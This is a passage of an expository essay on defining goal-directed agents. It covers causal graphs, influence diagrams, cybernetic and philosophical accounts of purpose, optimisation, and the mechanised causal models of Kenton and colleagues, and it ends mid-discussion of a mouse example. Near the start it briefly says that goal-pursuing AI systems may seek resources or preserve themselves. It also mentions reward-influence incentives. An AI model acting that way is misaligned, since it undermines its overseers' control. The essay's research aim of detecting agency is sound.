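# Defining goal-directed agents by causal structure and adaptive response

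## What it means to ask whether a system has a goal

A system is goal-directed, and so counts as an agent, when it behaves as it does because of the outcome its behaviour tends to produce. People readily apply this idea to one another, to animals and to companies, but less confidently to bacteria, thermostats and computer programs. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe agency as acting as if one were trying to push the world in some direction. Because of the "as if", a system can be an agent without being conscious or wanting things in the way a person does. It must be able to act, however, so a completely paralysed person would not count as an agent, however strong their wishes.

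It is difficult to tell whether a system produces an output because of the outcome it leads to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, contrasts a firm with a rock. The firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit. The rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, so it reduces the flow of water as well as any object could. The firm chooses its price because of the effect on profit, but the rock's size has nothing to do with the water and would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Someone who recorded only the price and the size, and how well they served to raise profit and reduce flow, would find no difference between the firm and the rock.

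When we say a firm set a price because it would increase profit, the later profit can't have caused the earlier decision. The explanation must refer to something already in place when the firm set the price. This could be a forecast, a history of trial and error, or the way the firm's prices depend on how customers respond to them. Definitions of goal-directedness differ largely over which of these counts.

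AI researchers have a practical reason to ask whether a system has a goal. A system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in circumstances its designers never foresaw, and a wide range of goals would give it reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. Economics textbooks name the decision-makers at the outset, but engineers often don't know in advance which things are agents. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, may consist of several components that train in separate phases, and the whole system may be goal-directed even if none of its components is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) raises the same concern on a larger scale, that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that no single member has. A test that takes the agents as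 given could not detect either kind of agent.

### Three families of definition

Structural definitions characterize agency by causal dependences, chiefly between a system's policy (the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes) and the effects of those actions. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. To apply this to the firm, an investigator would change how strongly customers react to prices, let the firm find out, and see whether it changes its price. What the firm is made of does not matter. The drawback is that the verdict depends on what would happen under changes that may never occur, so the investigator needs either experiments or a trustworthy model.

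A functional definition bases agency on the purpose of a system or its inner states, or on what those states do. Someone using such a definition might point out that the firm's owners set up its pricing department to earn money, or might trace how a profit target inside the firm triggers a revision whenever sales fall short. Recent writing on AI systems often uses functional definitions. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent by five operations organised around a task: perception, keeping track of the state of things, reasoning and deciding, acting, and adapting to feedback. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly defines agency as beginning once an aim organises how a system selects, orders and revises its actions. Such definitions match how engineers describe their own designs, but they are harder to apply to a trained neural network,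 where nobody has labelled the part that makes decisions.

Behaviourist definitions are based on patterns in a system's observable behaviour, particularly how well a goal predicts that behaviour. Their best-known precursor is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has goals if treating it as having them is a useful way to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version. The investigator starts with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system is assumed to favour. The system is then scored by how well the assumption that it optimises this function predicts its choices. Random choices score lowest. Jørgensen and colleagues extend the approach to groups, counting a committee as one agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully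 predicts them.

Defining goals by behaviour is attractive because it requires no access to the system's insides or its past, and it allows for degrees. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this is circular, because it defines agency by the behaviour that was meant to be evidence of it. A committed behaviourist can accept that description but deny that it is a fault, on the view that there is nothing further for the behaviour to be evidence of. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a more practical problem. A system that keeps missing a target may lack the goal or may only lack the skill, and its record of failures looks the same either way. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and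 deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because there are no sharp boundaries between goals. For example, a tennis player trying to win a match may play exactly the same shots as one trying to win it by a margin.

The families partly overlap. Kenton and colleagues' test also consists of watching behaviour, but under altered conditions as well as existing ones. Tugby (2024) notes in *The property of goal-directedness* that the "cybernetic" theory of goals, which explains them as a property of how a whole system is organised, has behaviourist roots.

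Two of the labels are also ambiguous. "Structural" can refer to dependences between a system and its surroundings, as in Kenton and colleagues' definition, or to the circuitry inside the system, as it often does in informal discussion among AI safety researchers. Systems with quite different circuitry can respond to their surroundings in the same way, as do a chess program that searches ahead and a table that stores the same moves. Rajcic and Søgaard use "mechanistic" for approaches that look for goals in a model's internal states, but in causal modelling a "mechanism" is the rule by which one variable depends on others, whatever hardware carries it out. Definitions based on circuitry fit more naturally in the functional family, because a pattern of activity inside a network can only amount to a goal through its effects on the rest of the network.

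"Functional" can mean having a purpose or playing a role. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama trace through the philosophy of biology a theory on which a trait's function is the effect it had while natural selection was shaping it. On this theory, a heart is for pumping blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts that pumped it. Role depends on what a mechanism does now, regardless of its history. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that concern role, since they separate the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. If a storm blew scrap metal together into a perfect working copy of a thermostat, each part would play the same role as its counterpart in the factory-made device, but on the historical theory no part would have a purpose.

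### Causal graphs and interventions

All three families make claims about what depends on what. The causal definition states its claims in a formal language, which a small example can illustrate. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use a garden with three variables: rain R (yes or no), the sprinkler S (on or off) and the grass G (green or brown). A variable is a feature of the situation that takes one of several values and that someone could in principle measure and set.

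An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second while every other variable stayed fixed. The causal graph of the garden has arrows from R to S, from R to G and from S to G. No chain of arrows leads back to its own start. A structural equation then states how a variable gets its value from the variables with arrows into it:

- S = on if R = no, and off if R = yes.
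- G = green if R = yes or S = on, and brown otherwise.

Rain has no cause within the model and falls on 30% of days. Under these equations the grass is always green, since the rain waters it on wet days and the sprinkler waters it on dry ones.

Now compare a neighbour who sees that the sprinkler is off with a neighbour who switches it off. The one who sees it off can infer that it is raining, and therefore that the grass is green:

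P(G = green | S = off) = 1

The one who switches it off learns nothing about the weather. The grass stays green only if it happens to rain:

P(G = green | do(S = off)) = 0.3

The "do" marks an intervention, which replaces the equation for S with the constant "off" and leaves the other equation alone. Modellers call this a hard intervention because S no longer responds to anything. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) notes that an intervention affects only variables downstream of it, whereas an observation can also change what one should believe about the causes upstream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines an intervention as any causal process that comes suitably from outside the system, so the cause could be a power cut as well as a neighbour.

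A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another rule, which may still respond to the variable's causes. If someone rewired the sprinkler to run on wet days and stay off on dry ones, it would still depend on the rain, but the grass would be green only 30% of the time. Soft interventions matter for agency because they can change how the world responds to an action without fixing the result. For example, resowing the lawn with a grass that needs less water changes the equation for G, and therefore the effect of watering.

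The same model can also be used to work out what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose the sprinkler is running and the lawn is green. Would the lawn still be green if the sprinkler had stayed off? The day must be dry, because the sprinkler never runs in the rain. If the day stays dry and S is set to off, the equation for G gives brown, so the lawn would not have been green. Asking what the firm would have charged if its customers had cared less about price is the same kind of question.

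### Influence diagrams

The garden model does not yet represent anyone's wish for green grass, but an influence diagram can. Decision analysts developed these diagrams in the 1980s. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows also represent causal influence. The diagram has three kinds of node. Round chance nodes stand for things that simply happen, square decision nodes for an agent's choices, and diamond utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses these shapes, which are the usual ones. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines utility nodes as having no outgoing arrows.

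Hammond and colleagues have a Mr Jones control the sprinkler. Rain becomes a chance node, the sprinkler becomes his decision, and the grass becomes his utility, for example 1 when green and 0 when brown. He sees whether it is raining before he acts, and the policy he chooses replaces the equation for S. He has four deterministic policies. Watering only on dry days and watering every day both give an expected utility of 1, because watering in the rain does no harm. Never watering and watering only in the rain both give 0.3. If Mr Jones is ideally rational, he chooses one of the two policies with an expected utility of 1.

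If Mr Jones settles on watering only on dry days, the influence diagram becomes the ordinary causal model again, with the same equations. But a rain sensor wired to the valve would follow the same equation and leave the same records. A footnote in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) associates causal graphs with describing a system by its physics, and influence diagrams with describing it by its aims. The records alone do not show which description fits the garden, but a change of grass might. If the lawn no longer needed water, and Mr Jones knew this before choosing his policy, he would probably stop watering, while the sensor would carry on. Kenton and colleagues represent such a difference in the graph itself by adding variables that stand for the rules.

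In practice, the modeller usually relies on judgement to place the square that marks a decision. Researchers use these diagrams to find out what an AI system would have an incentive to influence, and Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* that this can reveal risks before the system is trained. A misplaced square therefore makes the safety analysis unreliable. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement-learning design. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Together they act, for practical purposes, to bring about reward. But a modeller could draw the critic as the only decision-maker, with accurate prediction as its utility. That seems reasonable, but the resulting diagram implies that the system has no incentive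 to influence its reward, because the reward does not lie on the path from the critic's decision to its utility.

### Six test cases

Definitions are easiest to compare on simple systems. The rock, the thermostat, the frozen policy and the mouse below appear in *Discovering Agents*; the ball and the lookup table are stock examples in philosophy.

- A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.
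- A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever someone releases it.
- A thermostat that turns on a heater when the room is colder than a set temperature.
- A reinforcement-learning policy frozen after training, which still responds to what it observes but no longer learns.
- A giant lookup table that holds a ready-made response to every possible input.
- A mouse on an icy floor that can go left or right in search of cheese.

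## Feedback, persistence and plasticity: the earlier accounts of adaptive response

Unlike the rock, the ball in the bowl and the thermostat each return to the same state after a disturbance and reach that state from many starting points. From the 1940s onwards, engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by this kind of behaviour. They wanted a definition that would cover torpedoes and tadpoles as well as people, without supposing that a future event can cause a present one.

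### Purpose as negative feedback

One of the first accounts of adaptive response came out of weapons research. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried during the Second World War to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell could reach it. The device did not succeed, but working on it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a target. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth turned this idea into a general classification of behaviour.

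*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an outsider can detect. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something else. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback from the goal while it is under way, and feedback behaviour may or may not involve prediction. A cat chasing a mouse predicts, because it runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to.

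Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish a machine's own purpose from the purposes of the people who make or use it. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its own behaviour is not purposeful because its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A torpedo that homes in on its target does behave purposefully, because the target's position steers it. This steering uses negative feedback. The torpedo's behaviour depends at each moment on its distance from the goal, and signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot. They also describe how such steering fails. If a machine that chases a moving light overshoots badly, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake increasingly as they bring a glass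 of water to their mouths.

The paper is not entirely consistent about the role of feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour without such feedback. One example is a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any signal from the eye to correct. The strike could still fit the general claim if a signal from before the movement counts, since the snake saw the frog before striking. The other example, a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp although it cannot detect light, is harder to fit. No signal from the lamp ever reaches the machine, unless one counts what the person who aimed it could see.

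Rosenblueth and colleagues called their method behaviouristic and said that purpose, as they defined it, was independent of causality. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, nevertheless place them among those who define goals by internal mechanism, because negative feedback concerns how an object works. Whether an object uses negative feedback is also a causal question. A torpedo on course for a noisy ship may be following the sound or may have started out in the right direction. To find out which, an investigator has to move or silence the source of the sound.

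In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked the definitions on which the classification rests. He pointed out that a static object would count as behaving if other things moved around it. He also complained that the 1943 paper leaves "correlation" undefined. In everyday usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and by that definition a stone that has come to rest against a wall has reached a goal. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

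Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor objected to most of the paper. They described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being or a set of sensors and mechanical controls was steering. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks machines cannot have goals, but it does less to address Taylor's doubt about how to identify the goal. A car might follow a man to hit him or to watch him, and its movements could fit both until it catches up.

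Taylor himself proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He used "belief" broadly. If a man sits on a chair and it collapses, he had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel later objected that such accounts leave out much of biology. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, agrees with him that a tadpole's development into a frog has little in common with the deliberate pursuit of a goal.

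### Matching the response to the disturbance

A heated room gives a simple case of regulation. Suppose that the room loses 0.2 kilowatts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and that its heater can supply anything from 0 to 4 kilowatts. A controller raises the heater's output when the room is below 20 °C and lowers it when the room is above. Once the temperature has settled, the heater supplies as much heat as the room loses:

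heater output = 0.2 × (room temperature − outside temperature)

When it is 10 °C outside, the heater needs to supply 2 kilowatts to keep the room at 20 °C. If the outside temperature drops to 5 °C and the output stays the same, the room cools to 15 °C. The controller prevents this by raising the output to 3 kilowatts. It can compensate as long as the outside temperature is between 0 and 20 °C. At −5 °C the room only reaches 15 °C with the heater at full power, and at 25 °C the room is too warm even with the heater off. The controller would also fail if someone replaced the heater with a cooling unit, which is why Kenton and colleagues do not count a finished thermostat as an agent.

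In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff gave a formal account of this match between disturbance and response, which he called directive correlation. It involves four things. In the heated room, the outside temperature is an earlier condition that affects both the surroundings and the response; Sommerhoff's term for it is the "coenetic variable". The environmental variable, E, is the rate at which a room at 20 °C would lose heat. The response, R, is the heater's output. The goal, G, is that the room be at 20 °C. R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if two conditions hold over some range of values of the coenetic variable:

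- A change in the coenetic variable changes both E and R.
- Each resulting pair of values of E and R brings about G, and mismatched pairs do not.

Outside temperatures of 10 °C and 5 °C produce the pairs (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the room stays at 20 °C in both cases. With the mismatched pair (3, 2), it cools to 15 °C. The rock in the pipe fails the first condition because nothing that changes the pipe's width also changes the rock's size, which is the exact sense in which the rock's fit is an accident.

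Sommerhoff's conditions do not require feedback. A heater that took its setting from an outdoor thermometer and never measured the room could satisfy them, as could a snake whose strike depends on where it last saw the frog. His definition therefore covers cases that Rosenblueth and colleagues found awkward. The conditions also concern what would happen at other values of the coenetic variable, so a single successful response cannot show that they hold.

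Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), based his account on plasticity, the ability to reach a goal in a variety of circumstances. He counted a system's behaviour as plastic if, from its current state, it would reach the goal under more than one set of external conditions. This definition does not require the system to cope with the differences between those conditions in any particular way.

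Nagel did make such a demand, in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in lectures he published in 1977. On his "system-property" view, as Okasha explains, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. The system must have both plasticity and persistence. A persistent system stays on course despite disturbances because changes inside it compensate for them. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90%. If someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys excrete more.

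Nagel also required that the variables involved in the compensation be independent of one another, meaning that the value of one at a given moment must not determine the value of another at that moment by physical law alone. Heat loss and heater output are independent in this sense, because with the controller disconnected, the heater can run at any output in any weather. The two match when the controller is connected because of how the system is organised, so the match needs explaining.

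The biologist Ernst Mayr thought this emphasis on compensation was misplaced. He accepted that negative feedback helps a process reach its endpoint more precisely, but held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program starts and guides it. Nagel replied that the knee reflex is programmed too, yet few people would call it goal-directed. He also objected that observers judge whether behaviour is goal-directed without seeing the program. Okasha finds this second objection unconvincing, because how people recognise goal-directedness is a different question from what it consists in.

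### Does independence exclude the ball?

A ball in a bowl has both plasticity and persistence, but Nagel did not regard it as goal-directed, and the independence requirement was supposed to exclude it. The relevant variables appear to be the ball's displacement from the bottom and the force that pulls it back. Gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the force at each displacement, so the two variables are not independent.

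In a working thermostat, the room's temperature also determines what the heater does, so Nagel must mean that the variables could vary separately if one removed the controller. But someone could also change the force on the ball at a given displacement by tilting or reshaping the bowl. A defender of Nagel might answer that the controller is a distinct part that one can remove while leaving the room and the heater in place, whereas the slope of the bowl is not a removable part. Lee and McShea present Nagel's reasoning in roughly this way, saying that the ball has no internal mechanism made of several parts that respond to each other.

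A bigger problem is that the ball meets Nagel's independence requirement if it is described by its position and velocity. Someone can start the ball from any position with any velocity, so the two are independent in Nagel's sense. They also compensate for one another, since a ball to the right of the bottom soon acquires a velocity to the left. The requirement therefore excludes the ball only if there is some reason to describe it by displacement and force instead, and the requirement does not supply one. Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure".

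There are other ways to exclude the ball. Its behaviour is arguably passive under the 1943 classification, because whoever lifted it supplied the energy, though one could say the same of a wound-up clockwork toy. Mayr would exclude it because no program guides it. Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as temporary attractors in an organism's interaction with its surroundings. They require an action to begin and end in relation to its goal, as well as to compensate for disturbances. The ball fails the first requirement, because the bottom of the bowl does not prompt it to start rolling and the ball does not register that it has arrived.

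These proposals all assume that the ball must not count as goal-directed. Mayr and Nagel both believed that, apart from a few hard cases, they already knew which processes were goal-directed, and they judged definitions by how well they fit that classification. Okasha questions this, partly because biologists do not use "goal-directed" as a technical term. If there is no settled fact about which systems are goal-directed, a definition that includes the ball may be unhelpful without being mistaken.

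### Missing goals and multiple goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems about the goal itself. One is that the goal object may not exist. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but, as Lee and McShea explain, no signal from a non-existent object can correct their course. This is a direct problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues, who defined a goal as a relation to another object or event.

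A defender could say that the searcher is organised so that they *would* reach the object if it were there. This works well for a cat waiting by an empty mousehole, but it does not help with goals that nothing could achieve, as the philosopher Douglas Ehring argued against Nagel in 1984. Nagel's account requires a system to be able to find some combination of its variables that attains the goal, and no such combination exists for an impossible goal.

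A more promising reply places the standard of comparison inside the system. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems that control what they perceive. An alchemist can compare what is in the crucible with an idea of what the stone should look like and change the recipe when the two differ, so there is a real error signal even though the stone does not exist. On this account, the system no longer has to converge on anything in the outside world, and the goal is now an inner state that plays a certain role. This raises the question of whether successful regulation also requires a model of the surroundings, which is the subject of the good regulator theorem.

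Scheffler's other problem is that behaviour may fit several goals equally well. A torpedo that reliably reaches a ship also reliably reaches the ship's engine room and the loudest source of noise in the area. Its behaviour is equally plastic and persistent for all three, so neither property can single out one as its goal.

An experiment can often separate the candidates. The philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day, which keeps both the light and the oxygen around them fairly constant. Under artificial lighting, the two no longer vary together, and an experimenter can see that the plankton follow the light. Okasha notes that Wright had some of the biology wrong, since the behaviour probably helps the plankton avoid predators, but the method does not depend on that detail. The same method would work on a torpedo that homes in on sound. If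 one put a loudspeaker in the water some distance from a silent ship, the torpedo would go to the loudspeaker, which would show that it is heading for the noise.

However, the experiment uses more than the definition provides. Plasticity and persistence describe how reliably a system reaches some state under the disturbances it meets, but to tell apart two outcomes that always occur together, an investigator must create a situation in which they don't. Feedback also can't fully explain the behaviour of a system that really has several goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* observes that feedback accounts for how a system regulates its behaviour towards a target once it is active, but not for which of several targets becomes active.

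### Flint's optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) brought the idea of convergence back in work on AI safety. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The larger set is called the "basin of attraction", a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The definition applies to a whole physical system, including both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. For example, a building site counts as an optimising system if the builders, materials and plans are taken together. If someone knocks down a wall, the system recovers from the disturbance because the builders put the wall up again.

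A short computer program provides a precise example. To find the square root of 2, the program starts from an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², a quantity that is zero when x² = 2. Each step replaces x with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from x = 1, the first step gives 1.004, and further steps bring the estimate to about 1.414. If someone interrupts the program and changes the estimate to 3, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring it back down to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

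The program's basin is smaller than the one Flint describes, which is every number that the computer can represent. From x = −1 the estimate goes to −1.414 instead, and at x = 0 it never moves. From x = 30 the first step overshoots to about −78, and later steps take it further away. Like the heater, the program corrects disturbances only within a certain range, which one has to work out.

Several of Flint's examples show what the definition leaves out. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. A satellite stays in its new orbit after a nudge. The rock in the pipe also has no tendency to return if someone moves it. The ball in a valley does qualify. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree that depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but if the system also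 contains a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over.

Some people will find it uninformative to call the ball an optimising system. *Defining optimization* discusses attractors as "boring" optimisation, on the grounds that people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. It also raises the problem of trivial targets, where someone can claim that a system was optimising for whatever it ended up doing. Flint's definition rules out the crudest version of this claim, because the system must still reach the target after a disturbance. It is less clear how small the target set has to be. A system whose target set contained all but one of the configurations in the basin would hardly count as an optimising system.

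Flint suggests a further property, "retargetability", that might distinguish agents from other optimising systems. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would make it converge just as well on a different target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley, but no such change would make the ball roll uphill by itself. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

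Kenton and colleagues, who call this property "redirectability", object that Flint's account does not tell us which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment. They doubt that redirectability can make this distinction. In a causal graph, intervening on almost any variable will change where the system ends up, so a variable's ability to redirect the outcome does not show that it is a decision. Flint's requirement that the change be microscopic rules out some of these variables, but a small stone under one of the robot's wheels might also change where the ball ends up.

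The two sides have partly different aims. Flint does not think that every optimising system contains an agent. Nobody can say which part of a tree does the optimising and which part undergoes it. Likewise, a person trying to earn money needs a liver, but it would be odd to ask whether the liver is working towards a higher bank balance. For Flint, such examples are a reason to stop looking for the optimiser and study the whole system. That may be enough to predict where the world will end up, but it is not enough to decide which node in an influence diagram should be marked as a decision.

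### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea wanted to get away from the search for a definition. They took systems that people generally agree to be goal-directed and measured how persistent and how plastic they were. Their score for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves a system makes, G is the number that take it closer to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move would do so. Suppose that 60 of 80 moves go towards the goal. If half of all possible moves would have done so, P is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. If only a quarter would have, the same record is more impressive, and P is about 0.67. A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that never takes a wrong step scores 1.

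To measure plasticity, they plot the length of a system's path to the goal against its starting distance and fit a straight line. The score Q is 1 divided by the line's slope. If the system always goes straight to the goal, each extra unit of distance adds one unit to the path, so Q is 1. If each extra unit adds five units, Q is 0.2.

They applied both scores to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with a chemical attractant at one end. The bacteria swim in straight runs and then turn in random directions, but their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Over most of the channel, persistence was about 0.04, meaning roughly 52% of moves were in the right direction. Plasticity was 0.71 for one choice of finishing line and 0.50 for another. A human volunteer then searched 40 times with one fingertip for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at most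 distances from the source, and plasticity was 0.18.

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, and the volunteer did the reverse. The second conclusion is harder to accept than the first, because it depends on comparing the two species' scores, and Lee and McShea themselves warn that the experiments were too different for a meaningful comparison. The plasticity of the bacteria is also surprisingly high. If all moves were equally long, a system that went the right way 52% of the time would travel on average about 25 times its starting distance, but the fitted slopes were only 1.4 and 2.0. Differences in move length may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the calculation included only bacteria that reached the finishing line while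 the camera was recording, which favours those that took short paths. Lee and McShea mention this selection but do not expect it to bias the slope.

Lee and McShea's persistence score measures recovery from disturbance only indirectly. They reason that a disturbance leaves a system at some new point, so they count how often it moves towards the goal from wherever it is. This simplification is fair when a disturbance changes only the system's position, but the score would not show whether the system could cope with damage or with a change in the effects of its own movements.

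The scores also cannot show whether a system has a goal. The investigator has to know where the goal is before counting any moves, and Lee and McShea do not propose a threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed. A ball in a bowl of thick oil would move slowly straight to the bottom from any point on the side, so it would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, well above the bacteria and the human volunteer.

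*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* proposes a score that might treat such cases differently. The score is how often a system reaches a goal on average, minus a term for the goal's "triviality", which depends on how easily random actions would reach it. A system therefore gets little credit for a goal that almost any behaviour would achieve. To apply the score to the ball, one would have to define what it means for the ball to act at random, and so decide which of its movements are actions.

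## The causal definition: a system that adapts when its actions have different effects

The controller in the heated room fails if someone replaces its heater with a cooling unit, because it keeps following a rule that only suits a heater. Persistence and plasticity describe how a system handles changes in its circumstances while its actions still have the same effects. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

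The definition is based on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. The firm sets its price for the sake of profit, so it would set a different price if it "knew" that its customers had changed. Kenton and colleagues put "knew" in quotation marks, and their formal definition does not mention beliefs, so anything whose policy changes in the right way can qualify as an agent.

A policy covers many possible observations, so a system can do different things without changing its policy. The controller raises the heater's output at 18 °C and lowers it at 22 °C, but it follows the same policy in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues add two requirements that are easier to meet. An agent must have at least two available actions, and its choice between them must affect something. Mr Jones meets both requirements, but so does a rain sensor wired to the sprinkler's valve, so only adaptation distinguishes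 him from the sensor.

### Mechanism variables

The equations for the sprinkler and the grass are fixed parts of the garden model. To represent a policy that depends on what kind of grass is growing, a modeller needs variables that stand for the equations themselves. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced such variables into influence diagrams with several players. Game theorists usually describe a game before solving it, and the description does not show how each player's policy depends on the rest of the game. Kenton and colleagues adopted the new variables but removed the labels that mark decisions and utilities, because they want to discover which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

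The result is a mechanised causal model, which contains object-level variables and mechanism variables. Object-level variables describe what happens on a particular occasion. Each has exactly one mechanism variable, whose value is the rule by which the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the grass is how its colour depends on water, and this relationship differs between species. The mechanism for the sprinkler is Mr Jones's watering policy.

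An arrow runs from each mechanism to its own object-level variable. As in an ordinary causal graph, arrows between object-level variables cannot form a loop, but arrows between mechanisms can. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a worker who decides whether to go to university and a firm that sees the worker's education, but not their temperament, before deciding whether to hire them. The worker's best policy depends on the firm's hiring rule, and the firm's best rule depends on which workers go to university, so the mechanisms for the two decisions have arrows to each other and form a loop.

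Causal modellers often assume that mechanisms do not influence each other. This is reasonable for physical laws; air temperature, for example, depends on altitude in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. But an agent's decision rule depends on how the world responds to its actions, so the assumption is not reasonable for agents. An arrow from one mechanism to another is therefore a possible sign of agency, although such arrows also occur where there is no agent.

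### Interventions before and after the policy is settled

An intervention on an object-level variable changes what happens on one occasion without changing any mechanism. An intervention on a mechanism changes a rule, and other mechanisms may change in response. In games, these correspond respectively to what Hammond and colleagues call post-policy and pre-policy interventions. Agents can take a pre-policy intervention into account when they choose their policies, but a post-policy intervention happens after they have chosen, so they keep policies that may no longer suit them. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, call an intervention "visible" to an agent if the agent has an opportunity to adapt to it.

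Suppose an experimenter repeatedly puts a mouse in the same box, and the mouse can learn only from earlier trials. A change made in every trial is an intervention on a mechanism, because the mouse has time to discover it. If the experimenter instead changes something in a single trial, after the mouse has settled into a habit, that is an intervention on an object-level variable.

Measuring a mechanism also takes many trials. A mouse that runs right once may always run right, or it may choose at random. The experimenter has to wait until the mouse has stopped learning and then record how often it goes each way. Kenton and colleagues note that complete precision would take infinitely many trials.

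### The mouse on the ice

A mouse starts in the middle of a box with three squares in a row. It chooses to aim left or right (D), which affects the square it ends up in (X). That square affects whether it gets some cheese (U, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it aims with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse does not know where the cheese is when it chooses.

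If it aims right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | aims right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | aims left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

A mouse that wants the cheese should therefore aim right. Changing either p or q can reverse this, and changing both restores it:

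| p | q | Chance of cheese if it aims right | Chance of cheese if it aims left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the last row, the cheese is usually on the left, but the ice usually carries the mouse the opposite way from where it aims, so the mouse does best to aim right.

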